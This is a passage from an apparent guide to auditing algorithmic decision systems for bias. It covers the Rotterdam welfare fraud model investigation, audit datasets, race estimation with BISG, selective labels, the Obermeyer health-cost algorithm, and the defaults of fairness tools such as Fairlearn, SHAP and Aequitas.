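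Companies often cite the risk of leaks when they refuse to give auditors fuller access. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run tests through a restricted interface or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

If the company refuses access, a regulator may be able to compel it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data, but it covers only very large online platforms and search engines, so it would not help with a typical hiring screen or welfare system. Data protection authorities may have the power to audit such systems, but Zaccour and colleagues report that these authorities may lack the resources and usually choose other kinds of investigation.

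Courts can also order disclosure. A court order gave researchers individual records from a risk tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which let them compare how it treated different groups. Litigation does not always lead to disclosure, however. The UK government dropped a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it.

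Anyone can use public records laws, though these generally cover only public bodies. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a records request to get individual scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Auditors can also learn some useful facts without technical access. For example, France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

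### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model it had developed with the consultancy Accenture to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments, to produce a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had only their documents checked, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

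Lighthouse Reports sent more than a hundred records requests to public bodies in eight European countries. Its reporters describe the process in the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). They rated caseworker handbooks and privacy assessments as easy to get, source code and models as hard, and training data as very hard. When an agency seemed uncooperative, they asked for technical documents before code, because a broad request was easier to reject.

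Rotterdam was the most open from the start. It released the source code, a list of inputs, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. But it withheld the trained model, without which the reporters could not calculate anyone's score. The city argued that fraudsters could use the model to game the system. The reporters replied that most of the inputs were traits people could hardly change, and that the most influential was age.

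The dispute lasted a year. Rotterdam offered synthetic training data, and later supervised tests on an offline computer, but backed out each time. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the reporters' appeal. Its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later, the city agreed to hand over the model file. The reporters believe they would not have obtained it without negotiating outside the formal procedure.

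The reporters got Rotterdam's training data by accident. The city had refused to release it on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead, but the file with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names or postcodes. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the reporters decided to use the data and delete it after publication.

The whole effort took nearly two years, but simpler systems can be much quicker to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how its reporters took four months to obtain a Dutch fraud scorecard through similar requests and to confirm that other municipalities had continued to use it.

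### What the access revealed

With the model and data, the reporters could run two kinds of test, which Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. They first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to "man" and everyone in the other to "woman", and scored both. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from the gender input, because nothing else had changed. In both tests, they counted a person as flagged if the score was above the cutoff for the top 10% of the training data.

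| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing only that input |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parent | Over-represented among those flagged by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09, with one child |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |

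Most of the disparity for parents came from other inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as past relationships. Other inputs partly offset the penalty for being a woman, so comparing real groups understated it. The reporters could not have found this from logged scores alone. When they changed several inputs together, a "migrant mother" profile was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

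This is strong evidence about cause, because the reporters tested the model the city had used. The evidence on outcomes is weaker because the training data did not represent Rotterdam's welfare recipients. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, while a representative dataset would have had about 880. The figures therefore do not show the rates at which Rotterdam flagged actual recipients. They also describe only the model of 2020 and 2021, since the city retrained it every year.

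The reporters could not test for unequal errors, such as wrongly flagging women more often than men, because Rotterdam withheld the labels recording who had committed fraud. The internal documents did contain an overall evaluation, which found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Such a weak result would make any disparity harder to justify.

To learn about losses, the reporters had to interview more than a dozen recipients who had been investigated. They also asked recipients to request their own scores under European data protection law. The scores mattered because the city also chose people to investigate through random samples and themed studies, so an investigation did not prove that the model had flagged someone.

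Braun and colleagues cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had concluded that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. That conclusion supports a legal case against Rotterdam's language inputs, but the Institute was not ruling on this model.

The source code also contained a script to check whether groups such as women or young people were over-represented among high scores. Rotterdam confirmed it had not used the script, though it said similar internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. The city accepted the reporters' overall findings and said it had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

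## Building the audit dataset

An audit dataset has a row for each case and, ideally, columns for the system's decision, the person's group and the label. Few organisations keep all of these together, so the auditor usually has to assemble them. Each step in assembling them can change the measured disparity.

### Cases from the system in use

The log of real decisions is usually the best source for claims about outcomes, because it covers the people the system assessed and reflects the threshold in force at the time. Developers also keep test sets, labelled cases set aside to measure accuracy. These can help with claims about errors, but they may be years old or come from another employer's applicants, so a selection rate calculated from them could describe people who never applied for the job.

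New York's audit law leaves the choice of data open, according to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits. The population breakdowns in some published audits made them doubt that the data came from New York. They recommend using only the last 12 months of data, from hiring relevant to the city. A year is a reasonable default, but if the employer replaced the model in March, the records from before and after the change come from two systems, and the auditor should analyse them separately.

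Auditors should ask for raw records of each case, including the time, model version, score, threshold and decision, and should not expect the logs to contain fairness metrics. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Only 118 of their 5,733 calls to specialised libraries concerned fairness, and developers did not routinely log fairness metrics. Commercial vendors may log them more often, but there is little reason to assume so.

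Duplicate applications can distort the selection rates. Suppose 100 of the rejected applicants in group B had applied twice for the same job and were rejected both times. The log would contain 600 applications from group B, and an auditor who counted rows would get a selection rate of 32% instead of 38%. The impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.63. Counting each person once per job avoids this, but the auditor then needs a rule for someone who was rejected the first time and selected the second.

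Applicants who drop out before the classifier scores them have no row in the log. Suppose 2,200 people in group A and 650 in group B started the application form, but only 2,000 and 500 finished it. As a share of those who started, the screen selected 45% of group A and 29% of group B, a ratio of 0.64. The auditor should report this loss separately from the screen's selection rates, because the classifier did not reject the people who gave up. But a form that takes an hour or fails on older phones is part of the hiring process, and its effect is missing from a log that begins with completed applications.

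### Drawing and checking the sample

An auditee that picks the cases can leave out those that are embarrassing or hard to export. The auditor should instead ask for a complete list of case numbers, draw from it at random and request the full record for each case drawn. If the records are electronic, taking them all is usually better. A 10% sample of the invented screen's applicants would include about 50 people from group B, and the margin of error on their selection rate would be roughly 13 percentage points either way, which is enough to hide the whole gap between the groups.

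A log that seems complete may still be missing records, so the auditor should compare it with totals from other sources. The web form's server counts applications, a vendor that charges per application has invoices, and payroll records show who started work. If the server counted 2,700 completed applications and the log contains 2,500, the employer has to account for the other 200. In the worst case, they are all rejected members of group B, whose selection rate would then be 27%. Outside population figures can also help reveal gaps. In Barcelona, only a comparison with the city's labour force revealed that candidates aged 55 and over were missing.

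These checks make it harder to submit misleading data but cannot prevent it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators re-examine a small share of audited systems in depth, running each one with its developers to confirm that the submitted data reflects the real system.

They also object to a rule that lets New York's auditors exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. American Indian and Native Hawaiian residents each make up less than 2% of the city's population. Residents of two or more races make up about 3.4%, but the men and women in this group are each below 2%, so an auditor who examines race and sex together could exclude them too. Rates for small groups are unstable, but the auditor can still publish the groups' counts, or combine several years of data if the system has not changed.

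### Finding out who belongs to which group

People's own answers are usually the best evidence of their group, but many people decline to answer, and records of race were incomplete in the pymetrics study too. Missing answers distort the results most when they depend on the decision. Suppose everyone in group A states their group, and so do the 190 people the screen selected from group B, but half of the 310 it rejected do not. Group B's selection rate would appear to be 190 out of 345, or 55%, higher than group A's. Employers can reduce this risk by asking at the time of application, before anyone knows the result, and storing the answers where recruiters cannot see them.

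Auditors can also use linkage, matching the cases to a second dataset that records the trait. Some southern US states, for example, record voters' self-reported race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) combines North Carolina's voter records with car insurance prices by ZIP code. An auditor who linked job applicants to those voter records would lose everyone not registered to vote, including non-citizens, and would mismatch some people with common names.

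If neither works, the auditor can estimate the trait. The standard US method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. As Xin and colleagues write it, the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Both come from the census.

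Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. The applicant lives in a census tract, a small statistical area, that is home to 0.003 of all members of group B and 0.001 of all members of group A. The calculation is:

- Group B: 0.6 × 0.003 = 0.0018
- Group A: 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004
- Probability of group B: 0.0018 ÷ 0.0022 = 0.82

The address raised the probability that the applicant belongs to group B from 0.60 to 0.82, because a member of group B is three times as likely as a member of group A to live in that tract. Among 100 applicants with this name and address, about 18 would still belong to group A.

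The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a group, which is not quite true because relatives often share a name and live near each other. Broad categories make the assumption less accurate. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that the US census counts people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin together as Asian, although they have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The census figures also describe the general population, so 0.82 is probably too high if group B makes up a smaller share of applicants than of the population.

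The necessary surname tables rarely exist outside the US. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can generate. It then combines list membership with data on where the groups and names are found to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. The estimates were accurate on US voter files and on Lebanon's voter registry, which records religious sect. An auditor in Europe could try this, but would first need some records with known group membership to check the estimates.

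### How assigning people to groups distorts the gap

Once each applicant has a probability, it is tempting to put everyone in their likeliest group and compare selection rates as usual. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, show what can go wrong with an invented lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one:

| Neighbourhood | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Approved |
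|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 | 30 | Everyone |
| Low-income | 30 | 70 | No one |

The lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the neighbourhoods would assign everyone in the first neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone in the second to the disadvantaged group. The approval rates would then appear to be 100% and 0%, an apparent gap of 100 points.

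The alternative is to weight people by their probability of belonging to each group. Each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the other, and the reverse applies in the poor neighbourhood. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group. In a second example, the lender approves 73 people in the rich neighbourhood and 27 in the poor one, slightly favouring the disadvantaged group within each. The true gap is 10 points, but assigning everyone to their likeliest group gives 46, and weighting gives 18. The neighbourhood totals alone are consistent with any gap from 94 points in favour of the advantaged group to 14 points against it.

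Assignment can also shrink a gap. Chasalow and colleagues prove that within a single area, if names do not affect the outcome except through race, misclassification always pulls the measured gap towards zero:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of wrong members in one assigned group − share in the other)

If a fifth of the people assigned to each group actually belonged to the other, the invented screen's 12-point gap would appear as 7.2 points and fall within a 10-point tolerance.

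Auditors therefore cannot assume that the error runs in one direction, because it depends on whether the gap arises mainly between areas or within them. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that included self-reported race, estimating race from the census tract alone. Assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Requiring more certainty before assigning a race increased the overstatement, and a 90% cut-off would also have excluded 63% of applicants. Such errors can have large consequences. A US regulator, for example, had used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company.

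Regression does not solve the problem. Xin and colleagues found that using estimated race in a regression mixes the groups' effects together and tends to pull them towards the majority group's, even when most people are classified correctly. In their insurance data, classification errors also varied with the racial make-up and wealth of each ZIP code, so the estimated disparities could be too small or too large.

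Newer work recommends keeping the probabilities instead of converting them into labels. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned Florida voters to their likeliest race, they overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points. But disparities weighted by these probabilities can still be severely biased. McCartan and colleagues report that Black voters in North Carolina were 54.6 points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats, while the most popular BISG estimate put the gap at 24.1 points. Their own method, BIRDiE, gave 48.5. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area, so any link between surnames and outcomes carries information about race.

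That assumption may be reasonable for party registration. It fails if a hiring system or a recruiter reacts to names, which a bias audit is supposed to detect. In that case the auditor could use weighting, but should expect it to understate the gap if the system also disadvantages group B among people with the same name and address. Publishing estimates under both assumptions, along with a check using any applicants who reported their race, would show readers how much the results depend on the method.

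In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) proposes nine items for an audit to disclose and argues that each published rate needs a baseline beside it. In experiments on US census data, hiding some or all protected traits changed which bias-reduction method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Tomar kept the complete data for measuring the gaps, so these results don't show that missing traits are harmless. They suggest that auditors should measure how much their results vary by chance before blaming the missing data.

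### Legal limits on collecting protected traits

The law sometimes prevents organisations from holding the data they need to check for discrimination. US lenders may not discriminate by race, but for loans other than mortgages they generally may not record applicants' race. For mortgages, a separate law requires them to collect it. Chen and colleagues note an exception that lets lenders ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, solely to check compliance. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered letting insurers infer race to test for discrimination, according to Xin and colleagues.

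EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers (in practice, developers) of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. This also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, as well as providers of systems that are not high-risk. An employer that bought its hiring screen can therefore now rely on the exception, though only where using the data is strictly necessary and the employer meets six conditions:

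1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
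6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records understated every disparity they tested. The fourth could be a serious obstacle for outside auditors, whom the article does not mention. The employer could get around this by running the auditor's code itself and sharing only totals for each group, but the auditor would then have to trust the employer's grouping. The fifth makes the audit hard to repeat later.

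Article 4a permits employers to use sensitive data but does not oblige them to look for bias. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring will not apply until 2 December 2027.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Measuring errors also requires labels, and for many systems the decision determines who gets one. An employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, and a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

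If the invented employer hired everyone its screen selected, it could learn that 800 of the 1,000 people hired from group A and 150 of the 190 from group B were qualified. It would not know that the screen had also rejected 200 qualified people from group A and 50 from group B. From its records alone, anywhere from none to all of the 310 rejected applicants in group B might be qualified, so group B's true positive rate could be anything from 33% to 100%. The range for group A is 44% to 100%, so the employer could not tell which group has the lower rate.

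Auditors sometimes fill in the missing labels by assuming that rejected people would have done as well as selected people with similar records. This is risky if a recruiter rejected them for reasons that nobody wrote down. It is better to collect labels for a random sample of rejected people. Suppose the employer fully interviewed 100 of the 310 rejected people from group B and found 16 of them qualified. That would imply about 50 qualified people among all 310 and a true positive rate of 75%, with a margin of error from roughly 70% to 85%. The interviews cost money, but they also give some qualified people a second chance.

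In fraud detection, investigators find fraud only where they look. If a model sends them mostly to one group, the records will contain mostly that group's offences, and a model trained on those records will learn to send investigators back to the same group. Rotterdam's random investigations were valuable partly because they showed how often recipients broke the rules in a sample that no model had selected.

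### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Even a complete set of labels can have label choice bias, in which a model predicts the wrong target. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues give the examples of arrests used in place of crime and income in place of creditworthiness. The best-documented case is the health-care algorithm mentioned earlier, which *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined at a large US teaching hospital.

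The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a programme of extra attention from nurses and doctors. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th percentile. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people in the US each year.

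The researchers had scores and later health records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients with the same score on how much their care cost over the following year and on how sick they were. Because the hospital recorded costs and illnesses for patients at every score, selective labels were much less of a problem than in hiring.

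The algorithm looked fair when judged by patients' costs but not when judged by their health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Costs were similar despite these differences in health because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

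Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a better label in two ways, which are easy to confuse:

| Test | Black share of top-scoring patients before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: swap healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin are equally sick | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Retraining: predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost | 14.1% | 26.7% |

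The first result is better known, but no hospital could have achieved it simply by changing the label, because the simulation used patients' recorded illnesses for the year, which an algorithm has to predict in advance. Retraining is a better guide to what a developer could do, and it still nearly doubled the Black share. The retrained model was modestly worse at identifying patients with high spending. Patients in the top 3% of its scores accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted cost.

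Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients but chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions, the share would have been 29.2%.

The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates how sick they are, and the true disparity would be larger than the one the study measured. The laboratory results help because they do not depend on a doctor's opinion, but they exist only for patients who were tested. An auditor who replaces one label with another should therefore also check the new one against a measure that the organisation's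 past decisions had less chance to distort.

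## Loading the model and running the tools

An auditor needs a working copy of the system, or access to the live one, to explain the logged decisions or test what would have changed them. The auditor then has to check that the system reproduces the logged decisions.

### Rebuilding the system

The model may arrive as a file or as an endpoint, an address on the vendor's server that accepts a case and returns a score. For a file, the auditor records its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they do, and the versions of the software needed to run it. Some model files can run hidden code when opened, so it is safer to open them on an isolated machine. The vendor can replace the model behind an endpoint at any time. The auditor can usually catch this by sending the same 20 cases at the start and end of every session and comparing the scores.

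Preprocessing code usually turns an applicant's answers into numbers before they reach the model, and the auditor has to obtain or rebuild that code. If the employer fills gaps with a median, as pymetrics did, the auditor's copy of the code must use the median from the training data, not the audit dataset. Software updates can also affect this step. *Version 1.9* (2026), the release notes for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists a preprocessing method whose results may now differ slightly in edge cases. The auditor also needs to know the threshold for each job and whether a score exactly on it counts as "select".

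The auditor then wraps the model, its preprocessing and its decision threshold in a prediction function, a short program that takes raw records and returns a score and a decision for each. Every tool that needs the model should call this function. Otherwise an explanation tool might analyze the model alone, while the selection rates reflect all three.

### Replaying logged cases

The auditor tests the copy by running logged cases through the prediction function and comparing the results with the logged decisions. Suppose the auditor of the invented hiring screen replays a random sample of 1,000 of the 2,500 applications, and 985 decisions match.

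Even if the copy matches the employer's screen in 98.5% of 1,000 cases, the other 15 could change the audit's main finding. A typical sample would include 800 people from group A, of whom the employer's screen selected 400, and 200 from group B, of whom it selected 76. If all 15 mismatches were people in group B whom the employer's screen rejected and the copy selects, the copy would select 91 of the 200, or 45.5%. Its impact ratio would be 0.91 instead of 0.76, so it would show little of the disparity the auditor is trying to explain. If the mismatches were spread across both groups and ran in both directions, they would hardly change the ratio.

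The auditor should therefore sort the mismatches by group and direction, and then look for whatever else they have in common:

| Pattern in the 15 cases | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores very close to the threshold | Rounding, different software versions or a different rule for ties | Install the original versions and check the rule |
| All after a certain date | The employer changed the model or threshold | Get both versions and analyse the two periods separately |
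| All for one job | That job had its own threshold | Get the settings for every job |
| Missing answers | The copy fills gaps with the wrong values | Get the values stored during training |
| Same score, different decision | A recruiter overruled the screen before the log recorded the decision | Find out which step writes to the log |
| No pattern | Someone edited the records later, or the system has a random element | Ask for the original inputs and run the same case several times |

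Comparing scores is a stricter test than comparing decisions, because there are only two possible decisions and a different model could match most of them. If 985 decisions match but half the scores are off by 0.05, the auditor probably has the wrong version of the model.

There is no generally accepted pass mark for a replay. A sensible rule is to explain or report every mismatch, and to calculate selection rates from the log in either case, because the log records what happened to people. When the employer supplied both the model and the log, even a perfect match does not rule out that both came from a system it never used on applicants. Wilson and colleagues reduced that risk at pymetrics by watching an employee train and deploy a model.

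### Adding the groups and running the tools

To keep group membership out of the model's inputs, the auditor stores it in a separate file and joins it to the decisions by case number only after the model has run. If the files were matched by row order and someone had sorted one of them, the group labels would be assigned to the wrong people. Both groups' selection rates would then move towards the overall rate of 47.6%, and the disparity would disappear. Looking up a few dozen cases in both files is enough to catch this error.

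The next step is to calculate metrics for each group. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, calculates any chosen metric from separate lists of labels, decisions and groups. It requires labels even for selection rates, which do not depend on them. An auditor without labels can enter the decisions in their place, but must then ignore the error rates, because the screen would appear to make no mistakes.

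The usual tools for explanations are SHAP and LIME, two libraries that estimate how much each input contributed to a score. Foalem and colleagues found that developers do not routinely log SHAP values, which suggests that auditors will usually have to calculate new explanations instead of checking old ones.

Finally, the auditor saves the code, settings, software versions, outputs and seeds, which are numbers that make a program repeat the same random draws. Auditors would do well to copy *Measuring Group Fairness*, a Fairlearn tutorial that prints the version of each library it was tested with beside the version the reader has installed. Versions matter because these tools have bugs. Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* fixed a fault in its confidence intervals when some people's groups were missing. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), a March 2025 update corrected wrong values for missing data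 in some tree models, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits. An auditor who recorded the versions can tell whether an earlier audit needs redoing.

### What each tool takes in and puts out

Several well-known tools have gone a long time without an update. Piwheels' *aif360*, a page in an index of Python packages, lists no release since April 2024 of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM started. By contrast, piwheels' *fairlearn* lists a Fairlearn release in June 2026, and SHAP's developers released a version in May 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a page from a service that tracks open-source projects, shows that AI Fairness 360 supports only Python 3.8 to 3.11. SHAP dropped Python 3.10 in November 2025, so an auditor may have to install SHAP and AI Fairness 360 separately.

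Google's What-If Tool, which lets users explore models without writing code, appears dormant. When Ecosyste.ms checked in May 2025, the code had last changed in September 2024. It is less clear whether Aequitas, a toolkit built specifically for bias audits, is still maintained. PyPI lists 1.0.0 as its newest version, and a copy of the project list from DSSG, which hosts the code, shows an update in February 2026. LIME went years without a release after 2020, though SHAP includes a LIME explainer for tabular data.

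Companies also sell dashboards that calculate fairness metrics on a server. IBM's *Disparate impact evaluation metric* (2025) describes one such metric. Fiddler (2026), which sells monitoring software, issued a release in July 2026.

| Tool | Takes in | Puts out | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Labels, decisions and groups | Metrics for each group, with the largest gap and smallest ratio | Active |
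| AI Fairness 360 | Data with labels and groups, plus predictions | Metrics, explanations of the metrics and methods for reducing bias | No release since April 2024 |
| Aequitas | One table of decisions and groups, plus labels for error rates | Metrics, ratios to a reference group and a "fair" or "unfair" verdict | Some activity in 2026 |
| What-If Tool | A dataset and a model or prediction function | Interactive charts, and new predictions when the user edits a case | Apparently dormant |
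| SHAP | A model or prediction function, cases and usually background data | A number for each input in each case | Active |
| LIME | A prediction function, training data and one case | Weights for the inputs that mattered most in that case | Few releases; check before use |
| IBM dashboard | Outcomes for a monitored group and a reference group | A comparison of their rates of favourable outcomes | Commercial service |
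| Fiddler dashboard | Model outputs and protected traits | Fairness metrics, outcomes and performance for each group | Commercial service, active |

Fairlearn and SHAP are the safest choices for a new audit if maintenance is the only criterion. But a selection rate from an old release can still be correct, and the auditor can check any group metric by hand from the confusion matrix. SHAP values from a large model are hard to check by hand, so the auditor depends much more on the software for those.

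### What the default settings decide

Two tools can give opposite results on the same data. Suppose a screen selects 50% of the largest group, 41% of a second group and 60% of a third. Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.68. Aequitas by default compares every group with the largest one, which gives 0.82 and 1.20. At the example setting in Aequitas' *Understanding Output*, any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 counts as fair, so both groups would pass. The four-fifths rule compares groups with the one that has the highest selection rate, so an auditor applying it would need to change the reference group, which Aequitas allows.

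Aequitas can also fail a screen that treats both groups alike. The example run of its command-line report, with default settings, uses six measures, including one labelled "statistical parity". In Aequitas this means that each group makes up an equal share of the people selected, although the term usually means equal selection rates. A screen that selected half of each group in the invented example would take 1,000 people from group A and 250 from group B, a ratio of 0.25. The report labels a model fair only if it passes every measure, so this screen would be "unfair" because group B is smaller. An auditor should read the table of individual measures before repeating the verdict.

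The limits also differ between tools. Holistic AI, another toolkit, treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. A classifier passes if one group's selection rate is 0.82 times the other's, but the same classifier fails if the groups are entered in the opposite order, because the ratio becomes 1.22. Aequitas's range avoids this inconsistency because its upper limit, 1.25, is 1 divided by its lower limit, 0.8.

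Some tools report a difference instead of a ratio. By default, Oracle's library subtracts the rate for everyone else from each group's rate. A gap of 12 percentage points can come from selection rates of 50% and 38%, as in the invented screen, or from rates of 14% and 2%, where one group is seven times as likely to be selected. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) compare the two approaches and recommend ratios unless the application gives a specific reason to prefer differences.

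A result may also look more certain than it is. Fairlearn prints confidence intervals only if the user requests them. It estimates them by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the metric for each. For the invented screen, this would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.86 around the ratio of 0.76. According to Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation*, around 100 samples can give reasonable estimates. More bootstrap samples cannot correct for data that misrepresent the population.

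SHAP's defaults are easier to miss because they change what its numbers mean. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a popular tree model, SHAP explains log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose an employment gap has a SHAP value of −1. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but lowers 0.90 only to 0.77, so a SHAP value of −1 is not a fixed drop in an applicant's chances. For some other models, SHAP explains probabilities and returns one set of values for "select" and another for "reject". An auditor who uses the wrong set will reverse every sign.

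The auditor also has to decide whether to supply background data, the reference cases for the explanation. For a tree model, SHAP uses one method if the auditor supplies them and otherwise uses another that relies on counts stored in the trees during training. The two methods can give different values when inputs are correlated. SHAP's standard way of handling tabular data also keeps at most 100 background rows by default. A random sample of 100 from the 2,500 applicants would include about 20 members of group B, and a different sample could change the explanations. Since May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it samples the rows this way, but Python normally hides messages of that kind.

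SHAP also automatically checks that its values add up to the model's output. This catches some software errors, but it doesn't show that the auditor explained the right output or chose suitable background data.

### Running locally or uploading to a service

An auditor can run most of these tools on a local computer or upload data to someone else's server. Aequitas offers both, with a Python library and a command-line program for local use and a website for uploads.

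Uploading audit data exposes sensitive information to another party. The Aequitas website needs only decisions, groups and sometimes labels, so the auditor can leave out names and CVs, but the table may still record each person's race. In the EU, an employer relying on the AI Act's exception for sensitive data has to keep the data from other parties, which makes uploading difficult to justify. Running the tools locally avoids the transfer if the auditor has the model file. If the model is available only through a vendor's endpoint, every test case goes to the vendor, who can also see what the auditor is testing.

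Local runs are also easier to repeat because the auditor can keep the exact versions used, whereas the owner of a hosted service can update it between sessions. Fiddler's July 2026 notes, for example, list new defaults for a filter that detects sensitive information. That filter is unrelated to group metrics, but a similar change to a fairness setting could alter a result. An auditee that runs the dashboard also decides which groups and periods it shows.

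Dashboards are better for monitoring a live system between audits, since they can recalculate metrics as new decisions arrive. Some vendors, such as Fiddler, also let customers install the software on their own servers, which keeps the data in-house but still lets the auditee control the settings. For the audit itself, running saved code locally is the better default. If the employer will not let the data leave its premises, the auditor can work on a machine there.

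### Jobs that few tools cover

Most audit software helps with only part of the work. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. They counted tools at seven stages of an audit, and some tools fall under more than one:

| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
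| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Discovering harms | 43 | AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms |
| Collecting data | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Advocacy and redress | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, for people fighting benefit cuts made by algorithms |
| Getting access to models and data | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets, which displays datasets as charts |

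The number of tools listed under standards overstates how much usable software exists. Ojewale and colleagues defined tools broadly, so 75 of these entries are statements of principles or similar documents, and only 8% of the tools listed there include any code or data. The shortage is more striking for communication, where they found only two tools, both of which display datasets, and no public registry of audit reports.

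Auditors had doubts about the tools even where there were many to choose from. SHAP was the most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub, but one auditor at a start-up said of monitoring and validation tools, "I'm still not convinced of the validity, even, of some of those methods". Others complained that developers had stopped maintaining their tools, or that the tests used combinations of inputs no real person would have. Outsiders could not inspect the code of proprietary tools, which made up 42% of explanation tools and 22% of all tools.

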